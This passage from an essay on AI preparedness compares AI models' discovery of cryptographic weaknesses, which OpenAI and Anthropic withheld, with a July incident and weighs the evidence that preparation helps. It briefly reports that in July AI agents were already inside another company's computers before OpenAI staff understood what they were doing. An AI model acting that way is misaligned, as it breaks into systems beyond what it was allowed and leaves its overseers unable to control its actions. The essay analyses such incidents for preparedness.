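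In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The safeguards were apparently unfinished when the models made the discoveries. The request from the National Security Agency also suggests that the government and the companies had not settled beforehand who decides when such research should stop.

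A plan could have named that person, but not settled the disagreement about what to do. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that companies should disclose findings carefully but should not slow the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The disagreement is about timelines, though for a specific ability rather than for AGI. Someone who thinks secrecy can hold for two years will reasonably want a pause so that banks and governments can replace their codes, while someone who expects a rival's model to find the same weakness in three months will want defenders to know more, sooner.

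### Comparing July with November

The cryptography findings went better than the July incident, but they were an easier problem and might have caused less trouble even without any preparation. The companies controlled the information and could choose when to publish it, and a mathematical weakness does no harm until someone uses it. In July, the agents were already inside another company's computers before anyone at OpenAI understood what they were doing.

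Even if the two events had been equally difficult, comparing them would tell us little about whether preparation helps. Suppose preparation raises the chance of a good response from 50% to 70%. The prepared response would then go well and the unprepared one badly 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). If preparation made no difference and both chances were 50%, this result would occur 25% of the time. Someone who had considered both cases equally likely should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that preparation helps from 50% to about 58%.

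The details within each case are better evidence. Hugging Face lost time because it had no suitable model ready, though it could have prepared one in advance with little effort. OpenAI's staff saw an important sign on June 27 but had no rule that required them to stop. NIST had alternatives to lattices because it had chosen them years earlier. In each case, a specific preparation, or the lack of it, affected what people could do later. None of these preparations required a forecast of AGI, although NIST did have to judge that replacing the world's codes would take many years and should therefore start early.

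Until that replacement is finished, the security of many existing systems depends partly on other people's models not finding the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.
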